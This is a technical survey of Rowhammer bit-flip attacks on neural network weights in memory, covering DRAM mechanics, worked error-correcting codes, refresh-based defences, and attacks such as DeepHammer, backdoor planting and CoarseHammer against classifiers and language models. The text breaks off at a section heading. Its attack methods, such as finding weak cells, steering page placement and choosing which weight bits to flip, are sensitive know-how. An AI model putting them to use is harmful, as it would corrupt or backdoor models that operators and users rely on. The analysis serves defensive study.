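# Error-correcting memory and system-level protection of neural network weights against induced bit flips

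## How weights sit in memory, how bits flip and what error correction does

Rowhammer is a defect of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of nearly every computer. A program that opens one row of memory cells repeatedly and fast enough can flip bits in adjacent rows that it never accesses and has no permission to change. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) published the first systematic study of the effect, *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*. Security researchers have since used Rowhammer to take control of whole machines and to recover cryptographic keys.

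Neural networks are another target. A trained network's behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, which sit in DRAM like any other data while the network runs. An attacker who flips the right bits there can wreck the network's accuracy or plant a hidden fault in it without changing the copy of the model on disk.

Memory makers and system builders can protect against induced bit flips in several ways. They can refresh memory more often, or refresh only the rows that seem to be in danger. They can store check bits beside the data, so that the hardware repairs a flipped bit when it next reads it. Newer memory standards let the chip count how often each row opens, and an operating system can keep untrusted programs away from rows that hold important data. Judging these protections takes some knowledge of how DRAM is laid out, what a flipped bit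 does to a number, and which errors an error-correcting code can repair.

### Cells, rows, banks and refresh

A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, with a single transistor as a switch. The cells form a grid, with a wire called the wordline running along each row. Raising the wordline's voltage turns on every transistor in the row at once, and the charge flows along the columns into a strip of amplifiers called the row buffer. This is called activating, or opening, the row. Activation drains the capacitors, so the row buffer writes the data back into them. The processor then accesses the data through the row buffer until the memory controller (the circuit on the processor that sends commands to the memory) closes the row to make room for another. A bank is a block of rows that share one row buffer, so only one row in a bank can be open at a time.

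Kim and colleagues use the example of a 2 GB module of DDR3, a generation of ordinary PC and server memory. It has eight banks of 32,768 rows, and each row holds 8 KB. Rows in graphics memory are shorter, at 1 to 2 KB, according to *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025). An operating system hands out main memory in 4 KB pages, and two pages typically share a row, according to *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack on networks in DDR4 memory. A page holds 2,048 weights of 16 bits, and the row above or below it may well belong to a different program.

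Capacitors leak, so the memory has to refresh every cell before its charge drifts too far. Every row gets one refresh per refresh window, which lasts 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and 32 milliseconds in the newer DDR5 and in GDDR6, the memory used in graphics cards. The controller spreads the work over the window by sending one command at each refresh interval, and the chip refreshes a few rows in response. DDR3 needs 8,192 commands per window, one every 7.8 microseconds. In GDDR6 they come at most 1.9 microseconds apart (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *GPUThor*).

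Refreshing a row is electrically the same operation as activating it. Each activation of a hammered row therefore restores that row's charge but not its neighbours', so only the neighbours are at risk. For the same reason, a refresh can come too late. If a cell has already drained far enough for the amplifier to misread it, the refresh writes the wrong value back at full strength, and the error survives every later refresh until a program writes new data there.

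### How repeated activation flips a neighbour

When a wordline's voltage rises and falls many times in quick succession, some cells in the adjacent rows leak charge much faster than normal. Kim and colleagues did not look inside the chips, but they proposed three causes that at least one manufacturer accepted as possible. The voltage swing may couple into the next wordline and briefly turn its switches partly on, current may leak through conductive bridges between components, or energetic electrons may drift into the neighbouring row and alter its cells. They attribute the flips to activation rather than reading itself because, in a control experiment, many reads from a row that stayed open flipped no bits, while reads that made the controller keep closing and reopening rows flipped thousands on Intel machines.

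An attacker has to flip a bit before the next refresh restores the charge in its cell. In the 2014 tests, a row could be activated once every 55 nanoseconds, or about 1.14 million times in a 64-millisecond refresh window. The smallest number of activations within a refresh window that flips a bit is called the hammer threshold. It was 139,000 in the most fragile of the three modules that the team measured closely, so an attacker could make about eight times as many activations as needed.

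Thresholds have fallen since. Lin and colleagues collect the published measurements: 139,000 activations for DDR3, about 10,000 for DDR4, and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power memory that manufacturers solder to the board. HBM2, one generation of the stacked memory used in accelerators, has a threshold of around 20,000. Shrinking cells explain most of the trend. As *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) explains, smaller cells hold less charge and sit closer together. Manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh, a circuit inside the chip that samples busy rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but attackers found ways round it. Mutlu, who co-wrote the 2014 study, judged in *Retrospective* (2023) that there was still no efficient and completely secure solution.

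The 2014 study found bit flips in 110 of 129 DDR3 modules from the three big manufacturers, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. But only a small fraction of the cells in a chip are vulnerable. In the worst module, about one cell in 1,700 (0.06%) could flip, and Roy and colleagues cite a similar rate of 0.05% for more recent memory.

Each of those cells also fails in only one direction, because hammering only drains charge. Depending on the layout, a charged capacitor may stand for a 1 (a true-cell) or a 0 (an anti-cell), so a true-cell can flip only from 1 to 0 and an anti-cell only from 0 to 1. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) add in *RowHammer*, a short summary of the same experiments, that the errors are repeatable, with more than 70% of the cells that failed in any of ten runs failing in all ten. Chips of the same model nevertheless differ in which cells are weak.

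An attacker cannot flip any bit they choose. They have to find out which cells in the particular chip are weak, and in which direction each one flips, then get the victim's data to land on them with the right value in the right place. Steering the memory allocator to do this is called memory massaging. Roy and colleagues criticize earlier work on hidden faults (backdoors) in networks for ignoring this constraint. Two well-known designs needed 84 and 12 specific flips in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and the designers calculated which bits to flip without considering whether any chip could flip them. Hammering a real chip also flips unintended bits, and one in a bad place can spoil the attack. Lists of a network's most sensitive bits therefore overstate what an attacker can do on a given machine, though they are still a fair guide to what a defender should worry about.

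### Where the weights are, and for how long

Inference is running a trained network to get answers from it. On an ordinary processor, the weights are in DDR main memory, on modules that plug into the board. Gaming and workstation graphics cards, such as NVIDIA's RTX A6000, keep them in GDDR memory soldered around the graphics processor (GPU). Data-centre accelerators such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM dies in the same package as the processor. *Towards Memory Specialization* (Li, Abdurraman and colleagues, 2025) treats these as different packaging for one underlying technology. The packaging provides bandwidth, low power or capacity, but the cell is still one transistor and one capacitor. None of these memories is therefore immune to Rowhammer by design, although their thresholds, refresh rates and built-in protections differ a good deal.

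*Managed-Retention Memory* (Legtchenko, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest models have well over 500 billion weights, which take up between 250 GB and more than 1 TB of this memory, depending on the number of bits per weight. Such a model has to be split across several accelerators, since one NVIDIA B200 has 192 GB. The hardware reads all the weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), and the paper estimates that reads outnumber writes by more than a thousand to one. Operators do not update weights in place. To change models, they let running requests finish and then overwrite all the weights, usually at intervals of hours or longer.

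This pattern leaves weights more exposed than most data. A flip in a scratch buffer disappears with the next write, often within milliseconds, but a flip in a weight stays until somebody reloads the model, and every answer the damaged copy produces until then uses the wrong value. The attacker also has plenty of time. But data that never changes is easy to check in principle, because a checksum taken at loading time stays valid for as long as the weights are in use.

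### What one flipped bit does to a weight

How much damage a flip does depends almost entirely on which bit it hits. FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format common on GPUs, gives one bit to the sign, five to an exponent $E$ and ten to a mantissa $M$, and the number they stand for is

$$(-1)^{s} \cdot 2^{E-15} \cdot (1 + M/1024).$$

The weight 0.5 has $E = 14$, in binary 01110, and $M = 0$. If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes $2^{15}$, or 32,768. In general a 0 that turns into a 1 in this position adds 16 to the exponent and so multiplies the weight by 65,536. (A weight between 1 and 2 fares worse still: it becomes infinity or an invalid number.)

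The 8-bit integer format, INT8, works differently. Roy and colleagues write it as

$$W = \Big(-2^7 b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^i b_i\Big)\cdot\Delta,$$

where $b_7$ is the sign bit and $\Delta$ is a step size that turns the integers of a layer back into real numbers. The integer 5 is 00000101. With the sign bit set it is 10000101, which is $-128 + 5 = -123$.

| Format and value | Bit that flips | New value |
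|---|---|---|
| FP16, 0.5 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.5005 |
| FP16, 0.5 | highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| FP16, 0.5 | sign bit | −0.5 |
| FP16, 0.5 | lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| FP16, 0.5 | highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| INT8, 5 | lowest bit | 4 |
| INT8, 5 | bit just below the sign | 69 |
| INT8, 5 | sign bit | −123 |

A neuron adds up many products of a weight and an input. If most of those products are around 1 or smaller, a weight of 32,768 with an input of 0.1 adds about 3,277, which dominates the sum, and later layers then use the result. In a simulation study that Lin and colleagues built on, one flip of this kind cut a network's accuracy by as much as 99%, and almost half of the weights were susceptible. In Lin and colleagues' own experiments, flips in the mantissa had almost no effect.

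The one-way behaviour of the cells limits the attacker. Most FP16 weights have a magnitude below 2, so their top exponent bit is 0, and only a cell that flips from 0 to 1 can make them very large. A cell that flips from 1 to 0 can change that bit only in the rare larger weights, which it shrinks almost to zero.

A bit flip in an INT8 weight can do only limited damage. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight by exactly 128 steps, whatever its value, and the result stays within the format's range. Layers usually use most of that range, so the flipped weight is at most about as large as the layer's largest original weight. A single flip can reduce accuracy but rarely ruins the whole network, so attackers generally need several flips in carefully chosen places.

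### A small error-correcting code, worked by hand

The usual defence against stray flips in servers is an error-correcting code (ECC). For each block of data, the hardware computes and stores check bits, which together with the data form a codeword. When it reads the codeword back, it repeats the computation, and any mismatch indicates an error. The most common type is SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection). Richard Hamming worked out its core at Bell Labs in 1950.

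A version for four data bits has a codeword with eight positions, numbered 1 to 8. The data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits in 1, 2, 4 and 8. The check bit in position 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, whose numbers include a 1 when written as a sum of distinct values from 1, 2 and 4. Likewise, the bit in position 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, whose sums include a 2, and the bit in position 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7, whose sums include a 4. The encoder sets each of these three bits so that its group contains an even number of ones, then sets the bit in position 8 so that the whole codeword does too.

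For the data 1011, the code puts 0 in position 1, 1 in position 2 and 0 in position 4. The first seven positions then contain four ones, so position 8 gets a 0, and the codeword is 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0.

| What happened | Positions 1 to 8 | Group checks that fail | Number of ones | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | none | even | returns 1011 |
| Position 6 flipped | 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 2 and 4 | odd | inverts position 6, returns 1011 |
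| Positions 6 and 7 flipped | 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | even | reports an error it cannot repair |
| Positions 1, 3 and 5 flipped | 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 | 1, 2 and 4 | odd | inverts position 7, returns 0110 |

With one flip, the numbers of the failing checks add up to the position of the bad bit, so if checks 2 and 4 fail, bit 6 is bad. Two flips leave the total number of ones even but make at least one group check fail, a combination that a single flip cannot produce. The decoder can therefore detect a double error but cannot locate it, because flips in positions 2 and 3, 4 and 5, or 1 and 8 would all have produced the same check results.

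With three flips the total is odd, just as it would be with one, so the decoder proceeds as if there were a single error. The failing checks add up to 7, so it flips position 7, which was correct. This is called a miscorrection. Now four bits are wrong, every check passes, and the processor receives 0110 instead of 1011 with no warning. If position 7 had flipped along with the other three, the decoder would have found a valid codeword and changed nothing, and the processor would still have received 0110.

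The same construction limits the length of a SECDED codeword. Of its $r$ check bits, one checks the parity of the whole codeword. The other $r-1$ checks can pass or fail in $2^{r-1}$ combinations. If they all pass, no numbered position has flipped, and each of the remaining $2^{r-1}-1$ combinations can identify one position. Adding the overall parity bit gives a maximum of $2^{r-1}$ bits, and no other SECDED code with $r$ check bits can be longer. Four check bits allow 8 bits in total, as above, and eight allow 128, of which 120 are data. Server memory uses 8 check bits for every 64 data bits, well below this limit.

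Earlier analyses suggest that NVIDIA's workstation cards store 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues treat this as a SECDED code with 1 check byte for every 16 data bytes. That would make 136 bits in total, but a SECDED code with 8 check bits can cover at most 128, including the check bits. A code with this layout can correct every single-bit flip, but it must miss or miscorrect some double flips. If the card instead computes its 16 check bits over all 32 bytes, it has more than enough, since SECDED would need only 10. Flip counts that assume the 16-byte layout are therefore a little less certain than they look.

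### Errors that stop the machine and errors that do not

An error that the code detects but cannot repair is a detected uncorrectable error (DUE). Its effects depend on the hardware and are usually drastic. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation of GPUs, a DUE ends every running program and the card needs a reset. Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when wrong data reach the program with no error raised. A DUE causes an outage, after which the system loads clean weights, while SDC leaves the network running with weights that somebody else has changed.

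A 72-bit codeword handles triple flips somewhat better than the toy version because it uses only 72 of the 128 available combinations. Some triples therefore point to a position that does not exist, and the decoder can report an error. If triples fall evenly over the combinations, a little over half of them (72 in 128) are miscorrected. SECDED can thus detect some triple flips but cannot guarantee it, so the 2014 study overstates the limit when it says that SECDED cannot detect three or more flips in a word.

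Kim and colleagues hammered every row of three modules at close to the maximum rate and counted how often several flips fell in the same word. The modules were the most vulnerable they had from each of two manufacturers and the second most vulnerable from the third.

| Module (manufacturer) | 1 flip in a 64-bit word | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,709,721 | 181,856 | 2,248 | 18 |
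| B | 2,632,280 | 13,638 | 47 | 0 |
| C | 141,821 | 42 | 0 | 0 |

SECDED would have repaired 98% of the damaged words in module A. The 2,266 words with three or four flips could have silently passed on bad data, and the study concluded that SECDED is not failsafe.

These numbers are close to what chance would produce. Module A had about 10 million weak cells among some 268 million words. If those cells were scattered at random, roughly 182,000 words would be expected to have two, 2,280 to have three and 21 to have four. The table shows 181,856, 2,248 and 18. If weak cells fall at random, the number of words with three grows with the cube of the weak cells' density. Module B had about a quarter as many weak cells as A and about a fiftieth as many words with three. Module C had a seventieth as many weak cells as A and no words with three.

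Because of that steep dependence, a SECDED code gives almost complete protection against an attack that can flip only a few scattered cells, as two flips will hardly ever fall in one word, let alone three. The protection weakens quickly against attacks that flip many more cells. On graphics cards, this change took about a year. ECC was enough against the early attacks, but GPUThor produced hundreds of times more flips and defeated it. Even when three flips in one word are rare on average, an attacker can spend hours searching for a single case. That case is usable if it is in a place where the victim's data will go and the stored bits have the values that those cells can lose.

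### What the attacker can do

Nearly all the work on Rowhammer and neural networks assumes roughly the same attacker, someone who can run an ordinary program without administrator rights on the machine or GPU that holds the victim's weights. The attacker cannot read or write the victim's memory directly and has no physical access to the hardware. In a cloud, the attacker and victim may be customers who take turns on one GPU, which NVIDIA's own scheduling tools allow. The operating system's memory protection does not prevent the attack, because the attacker's program accesses only its own rows.

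The attacker's program needs to know which of its addresses share a bank and which rows are neighbours. Hardware makers often keep this mapping secret, so the attacker recovers it by timing reads. Two addresses in different rows of one bank take longer to read alternately, because the controller must close one row before opening the other. In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues worked out the layout of an A6000 this way, although NVIDIA hides physical addresses even from privileged software. The attacker then hammers their own memory to find weak cells, frees the chosen piece, and relies on the allocator to give it to the victim.

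Papers differ in their other assumptions. Roy and colleagues assume that the attacker has a full copy of the network, which is realistic for models that anyone can download but not for those a company keeps private. They also assume that the attacker returns to the same physical machine often enough to make one survey of its weak cells worthwhile. GPUHammer assumes that ECC is off, while GPUThor assumes that it is on. GPUThor also considers an attacker with no neighbour, who corrupts the page tables (the records that map a program's addresses to physical memory) to take over the machine.

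Some deployments do not fit this description. A customer who only sends prompts to a hosted model does not run their own code on its hardware. On large inference clusters like those Legtchenko and colleagues describe, all requests at a given time are for one model, so there may be no reason to run outside code there. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer separate memory channels, and its confidential-computing mode reserves whole GPUs for one virtual machine. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that either one defeats their attack on another tenant's weights, because the two tenants' data then never share a bank.

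## DeepHammer: aiming flips at the weights of a deployed network

An attacker who shares memory with a network must identify which bits to flip and then make the chip flip them. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) did both on an ordinary desktop computer. Flipping between 2 and 24 chosen bits reduced the accuracy of 8-bit image and speech classifiers to roughly that of guessing. They describe this as the first end-to-end attack on quantized weights, meaning weights rounded to short integers. Earlier work had concentrated on floating-point networks, which are much easier to break.

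### Single flips in floating-point networks

For GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues drew on a simulation study, *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019). Hong's team flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers and measured accuracy after each flip. They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In nearly every network 40 to 50% of the weights were vulnerable, and every network had at least one weight where a flip reduced accuracy by more than 90%. The team tested the smallest networks exhaustively. That would have taken 942 days for VGG16, a large classifier, so they sampled 20,000 of its weights and flipped only the top exponent bit of each, which probably undercounts the vulnerable weights.

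In the five networks where the team compared flip directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did enough damage to pass the threshold.

Hong and colleagues first built the attack on a physical machine, but decided that results from their own modules would not generalize. For the final Rowhammer experiments they instead used a published database of weak cells in 12 memory configurations. An attacker who could aim the flips had to hammer a median of 64 rows to find a usable cell, which takes about 13 seconds at 200 milliseconds a row. The worst case was 4,679 rows, or about 16 minutes. An attacker who could not aim, and whose flips landed anywhere in the victim program, still damaged VGG16 in an average of 15.6 of 25 runs, ranging from 24 on one configuration to 1 on another. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program, so stray flips seldom exposed the attack.

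Quantization appeared to protect weights against bit flips. In one small digit classifier, 49% of the floating-point weights were vulnerable, but none were after the team converted them to 8-bit integers.

### Choosing bits that the chip can flip

Yao and colleagues confirmed that quantized networks tolerate random bit flips. A hundred random flips in an 8-bit ResNet-20 lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. Their attack therefore has to target specific bits, and it starts with two stages of preparation.

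DeepHammer first surveys the chip for weak cells. On a test machine with an Intel i7-3770 processor and one or two 4 GB DDR3 modules, the survey took about five hours per bank and found some 600,000 weak cells.

The attacker then searches for damaging bits, using a full copy of the weights and a small batch of test data to compute a gradient, which estimates how fast the network's error grows as each bit changes. The search takes the top few bits in every layer, flips each in a private copy and ranks them by the accuracy lost. It then checks the ranked bits against the survey of weak memory cells, because the attacker can influence which physical page receives a piece of the weights but cannot shift the piece within the page. A bit at position 5,000 of its page is reachable only if some page has a weak cell at position 5,000 that flips the right way. If none does, the search moves on to the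 next bit on the list. It keeps adding flips, at most one per page, until the network's accuracy is no better than random guessing. Computing one such list takes about two minutes.

The other two stages happen on the victim's machine. Linux tends to give the most recently freed pages to the next program that requests memory, so the attacker frees the chosen pages just before the weights load. Then the attacker hammers the rows on either side. Extra flips surprisingly made the damage smaller, and more than 60% of the pages with any weak cell had at least two. Yao and colleagues therefore chose the data in the neighbouring rows so that only the intended cell would flip.

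The memory controller scrambles data with a random seed that it picks at startup, so a cell that flipped from 1 to 0 before a reboot may flip from 0 to 1 afterward. The weak cells stay in the same places, so the attacker only had to retest the relevant ones, which took a few minutes.

### Twelve networks

The table gives the accuracy after every bit on the shortest list has flipped. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small image sets with ten classes each, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Speech Commands has twelve.

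| Data | Network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 90.20 | 10.00 | 3 |
| Speech Commands | VGG-11 | 96.36 | 3.43 | 5 |
| Speech Commands | VGG-13 | 96.38 | 3.25 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 90.70 | 10.92 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 84.40 | 10.46 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 89.40 | 10.27 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.24 | 10.82 | 13 |
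| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 57.00 | 0.16 | 18 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 72.01 | 0.19 | 2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.52 | 0.19 | 24 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 72.78 | 0.18 | 23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 75.56 | 0.17 | 23 |

On the real machine, hammering the 13 bits for VGG-16 took 66 seconds, and every attack finished in under ten minutes, including retesting. A network's size does not predict its resistance very well. Two flips were enough to defeat MobileNet-V2, while ResNet-20, with about an eighth as many weights, took 21.

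The most useful experiment for a defender is probably the one in which Yao and colleagues simulated sturdier memory by discarding all but one in a thousand of the weak cells they had found. The attack still broke AlexNet and VGG-11. It failed on VGG-16 and on ResNet-20, whose weights fill so few pages that the search ran out of flips to choose from. A defence that removes 99.9% of flips would therefore have protected two of the four networks.

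Protecting only the most vulnerable bits also did little to weaken the attack. DeepHammer simulated this defense on VGG-16 by excluding the bits its search had found and searching again, ten times over. Any scheme that protects selected weights, as DNN-Defender does by moving their memory rows, has to account for how many other bits an attacker could flip instead.

### A backdoor within the limits of real chips

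A backdoor is harder to notice than a sudden drop to random guessing, because the network behaves normally until an input carries a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, planted one with Rowhammer after asking how many flips per page an attacker can realistically expect.

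Suppose that a page has $S = 32{,}768$ bits, of which $n$ on average are weak and flip in the required direction, and that the attacker has surveyed $N$ pages. The chance that at least one page can flip $k$ given bits is roughly

$$p = 1 - \Big(1 - (n/S)^k\Big)^N .$$

For a 128 MB survey ($N$ = 32,768 pages), Tol and colleagues estimate that finding a page with weak cells at all the chosen positions is nearly certain for one bit, 3% likely for two and 0.003% likely for three. These odds are too high, because they assume 34 weak cells per page, whereas the 381,962 cells the team found average about 12. They also count cells that flip in either direction, although each chosen bit must flip in a particular one. With six suitable cells per page, the formula gives 99.7% for one bit and about 0.1% for two, though clusters of weak cells would improve the odds for two. Under either estimate, an attacker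 should plan on one chosen flip per page.

The team designed the backdoor around this limit, optimizing the trigger and the weight changes together while spreading the flips over the whole network, with at most one per page. On a desktop whose DDR4 memory had Target Row Refresh, 10 flips made ResNet-20 classify 92.67% of triggered images as the target class, and accuracy on normal images fell only from 91.78% to 89.04%. ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed 1,475 flips for 96.20% success and lost about seven percentage points of accuracy. A rival design needed 44 flips in ResNet-20, but the memory could produce only one of them, and the success rate dropped from 95% to under 5%.

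Hammering also produced about four unplanned flips per target page. Tol and colleagues found that these mattered little in 8-bit weights. Roy and colleagues disagree, arguing that such results often come from one favourable chip and may not carry over to others. In their own attack, ROBBIN, they choose which weights to place in a page based on every flip the page is known to produce. It reached close to 90% success on three DDR4 chips and kept accuracy above 83%. Unplanned flips may have protected some networks from older attacks, but a defender should not rely on them.

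### How few flips break a language model

Language models often have over a hundred times more weights than image classifiers, and this redundancy might help them tolerate bit flips. Even a small language model mostly tolerates random flips. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports a test on OPT-125M, which has about 125 million weights, stored mostly as 8-bit integers. At a rate of three flips per 10,000 bits, the model failed catastrophically in 26 of 500 trials and stayed close to normal in most.

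In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) searched seven models of 1.7 to 14 billion weights for the single most damaging bit. In BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, one flip was always enough to push accuracy below random guessing. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68% to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%, and 52 different bits could each push it below 25%. When flips were confined to 8-bit weights, one was enough in 11 of 14 cases. The search rejects any flip that takes a weight outside the normal range of its layer, so a simple range check would miss the change. These are the best results from three runs on 100 questions, and the flips were made in software. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) therefore classes the result as a simulated fault, not a physical attack.

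Bit flips can also raise the operator's costs. In *BitHydra* (2025), one to four flips made models keep generating text, in one case up to the 2,048-token limit on all 100 test prompts.

Bit-flip attacks have now been demonstrated on language models in physical hardware as well. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) noticed that quantized models keep a few small groups of numbers at high precision, such as the normalization weights in language models. A flip almost anywhere in these groups tends to do far more harm than one in the 8-bit weights. Their attack, CoarseHammer, targets these groups and accepts whichever bits flip. It needs the network's architecture but not its weights or any data. On an Intel desktop platform with Target Row Refresh, the median attack reduced the MMLU accuracy of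 four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights from between 56% and 63% to 25%.

Targeting any bit in a group, rather than one exact bit, also lets the attack work on memory with fewer weak cells. On a simulated module with one weak bit per hundred million, scanning 1 GiB finds about 86 weak cells. The chance that one of them matches an exact target bit is 0.26%, but the chance of matching any bit in a target group is at least 95% for all six classifiers tested. DeepHammer never succeeded on that module, while CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs.

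### What the attacker depends on

Each of these attacks needs several things to go right, and different protections remove different ones.

| The attacker needs | Protection that takes it away |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the weights, or at least of the architecture | None in the memory system |
| A weak cell in a useful position that flips the right way | Sturdier chips |
| Control over which physical page receives the weights, and access to rows beside it | Isolating or moving the rows that hold weights |
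| Enough activations before the next refresh | Faster refresh, Target Row Refresh, activation counting |
| A flipped bit that reaches the processor unrepaired | Error-correcting codes |
| A damaged copy that stays in use | Checksums and reloading |

Keeping the weights secret is the weakest of these defenses, because CoarseHammer works without them. Refresh-based protections have to stop nearly every flip, since the attacks worked well even when weak cells were sparse. Isolation works regardless of the number of weak cells, as long as the attacker can't access any row close enough to the weights to disturb them.

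None of these studies had to deal with ECC. Hong and colleagues simulated flips using a database of weak cells, so no memory controller could correct them. Yao and colleagues and Tol and colleagues used desktop processors and mention ECC only to cite research that bypassed it. Guo and colleagues, who flip single bits, in effect assume that any bit can change and that nothing repairs it.

SECDED would have stopped DeepHammer as published. The attack flips one bit per page, so each flip is alone in its 64-bit word and the code corrects it. SECDED would also correct a single flip in a language model, however damaging. The attacker could not easily have switched to triple flips on that module. If its 600,000 weak cells were scattered at random among some 540 million words, about 335 words would have two and probably none would have three. The real counts are likely higher, because random scatter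 would give only a quarter of the vulnerable pages a second weak cell, and the team saw more than 60%. To get wrong data past SECDED, an attacker would have to start from the rare words with three weak cells and then look for weights that could do damage there, which reverses the order of DeepHammer's search.

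## Faster refresh and Target Row Refresh in DDR4 memory

An attacker has to drain a victim cell before its next refresh, so the simplest defence is to refresh the whole memory more often. The number of activations that fit into one refresh window is

$$N_{\max} = \frac{t_{\text{window}}}{t_{RC}},$$

where $t_{RC}$, the row cycle time, is the shortest gap that the memory allows between two activations in the same bank. In DDR4 the window lasts 64 milliseconds and the row cycle time is about 45 nanoseconds in most modules, so an attacker gets at most 1.4 million activations. A desktop processor manages fewer in practice. Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues (2022), in *BLACKSMITH*, put it at about 100 per refresh interval, or 819,000 per window. Either number is far more than the attacker needs. When Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020), in *TRRespass*, switched refresh off, DDR4 cells began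 to flip after as few as 45,000 activations.

### The price of faster refresh

Kim and colleagues varied the refresh window between 10 and 128 milliseconds on three DDR3 modules, one from each major manufacturer. The number of bit flips fell roughly with the sixth or seventh power of the window as it shortened. Their fitted curves imply that refreshing twice as often leaves about one flip in 75 on the worst module and one in 160 on the other two. But the worst module had around a million flips in the single bank they tested, so more than 10,000 would remain. Yao and colleagues' DeepHammer attack still broke two of four networks after they had discarded 999 of every 1,000 weak cells.

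In the most fragile modules from each of the three manufacturers, flips stopped completely at refresh windows of 8.2, 9.8 and 14.7 milliseconds, which means refreshing 7.8, 6.5 and 4.3 times as often as normal. Memory cannot serve reads or writes while it refreshes, and DDR3 modules already spent 1.4 to 4.5% of their time refreshing at the normal rate. At 8.2 milliseconds the share would be 11 to 35%. Kim and colleagues give no figure for energy, but each pass over the rows uses about the same energy regardless of how often the passes occur, so the 8.2-millisecond window would raise the energy spent on refresh nearly eightfold.

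According to Frigo and colleagues, BIOS vendors first responded to Rowhammer by only doubling the refresh rate, which by the same arithmetic takes 2.8 to 9% of the memory's time. They cite earlier work that found doubling, and even quadrupling, ineffective. Phone memory is sometimes refreshed less often than the nominal rate. Most of the LPDDR4X devices (a low-power relative of DDR4) that Jattke and colleagues tested ran with refresh commands at four times the nominal interval, because this type of memory adjusts its refresh rate to the temperature.

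Lower thresholds make complete protection by refresh impractical. Refreshing every row once takes 0.9 to 2.9 milliseconds regardless of the window's length, which is 1.4 to 4.5% of a 64-millisecond window. To keep an attacker below $N$ activations, the rest of the window can last no longer than $N \cdot t_{RC}$. For $N$ = 50,000 that is 2.25 milliseconds, so the memory would spend between 28% and 56% of its time refreshing.

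### PARA: refreshing a neighbour at random

It is much cheaper to refresh only the rows next to a busy one. Kim and colleagues proposed doing this by chance, in a scheme they called PARA (probabilistic adjacent row activation). Whenever the memory controller closes a row, it refreshes one of the two neighbours with a small probability $p$, picking either side with equal odds. A particular neighbour therefore misses out with probability $1 - p/2$ each time, and the chance that it misses out $N$ times in a row is

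$$\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)^{N}.$$

The controller needs no counters or record of past activity. With $p = 0.001$, the chance is $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ at a hammer threshold of 50,000 and 0.082, or about one in twelve, at a threshold of 5,000.

Kim and colleagues converted the first number into a 0.7% risk of a flip per year of attack, assuming an attacker who makes exactly 50,000 activations in each refresh window and then waits for the next. An attacker who never pauses succeeds far more often. At 45 nanoseconds per activation, PARA refreshes a given victim about 11,000 times a second, and each refresh starts a new attempt. Over a year, the attacker makes about 350 billion attempts and succeeds about five times. If the threshold were 5,000 activations, the same attacker would succeed about 900 times a second.

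As the threshold falls, $p$ must rise in inverse proportion to keep the odds per attempt the same. The table compares this increase with the overhead of stopping the same attack by faster refresh alone.

| Hammer threshold | Share of time spent refreshing, if refresh alone must stop the attack | $p$ that keeps PARA's odds at $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 139,000 (fragile DDR3) | 13–32% | 0.0004 |
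| 50,000 | 28–56% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 67–86% | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 80–93% | 0.01 |

PARA's overhead looks small beside the figures in the middle column. In a simulation of 29 programs, it slowed the processor by 0.2% on average and 0.75% at worst. Kim and colleagues set $p$ to 0.005 for this test, five times the value they used for two neighbours, because manufacturers remap faulty rows, which can leave one row with as many as ten neighbours. Allowing for ten neighbours at a threshold of 5,000 would raise $p$ to 0.05, and the controller would make one extra activation for every 20. Jattke and colleagues, citing *Revisiting RowHammer*, judge that the overhead of extra refreshes has become prohibitive in recent chips.

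The controller also has to know which rows are physically adjacent, and manufacturers mostly keep this secret. Without the layout, the controller can only refresh every row in the bank. A circuit inside the memory chip avoids this problem, and in DDR4 the manufacturers put the protection there.

### How Target Row Refresh chooses rows

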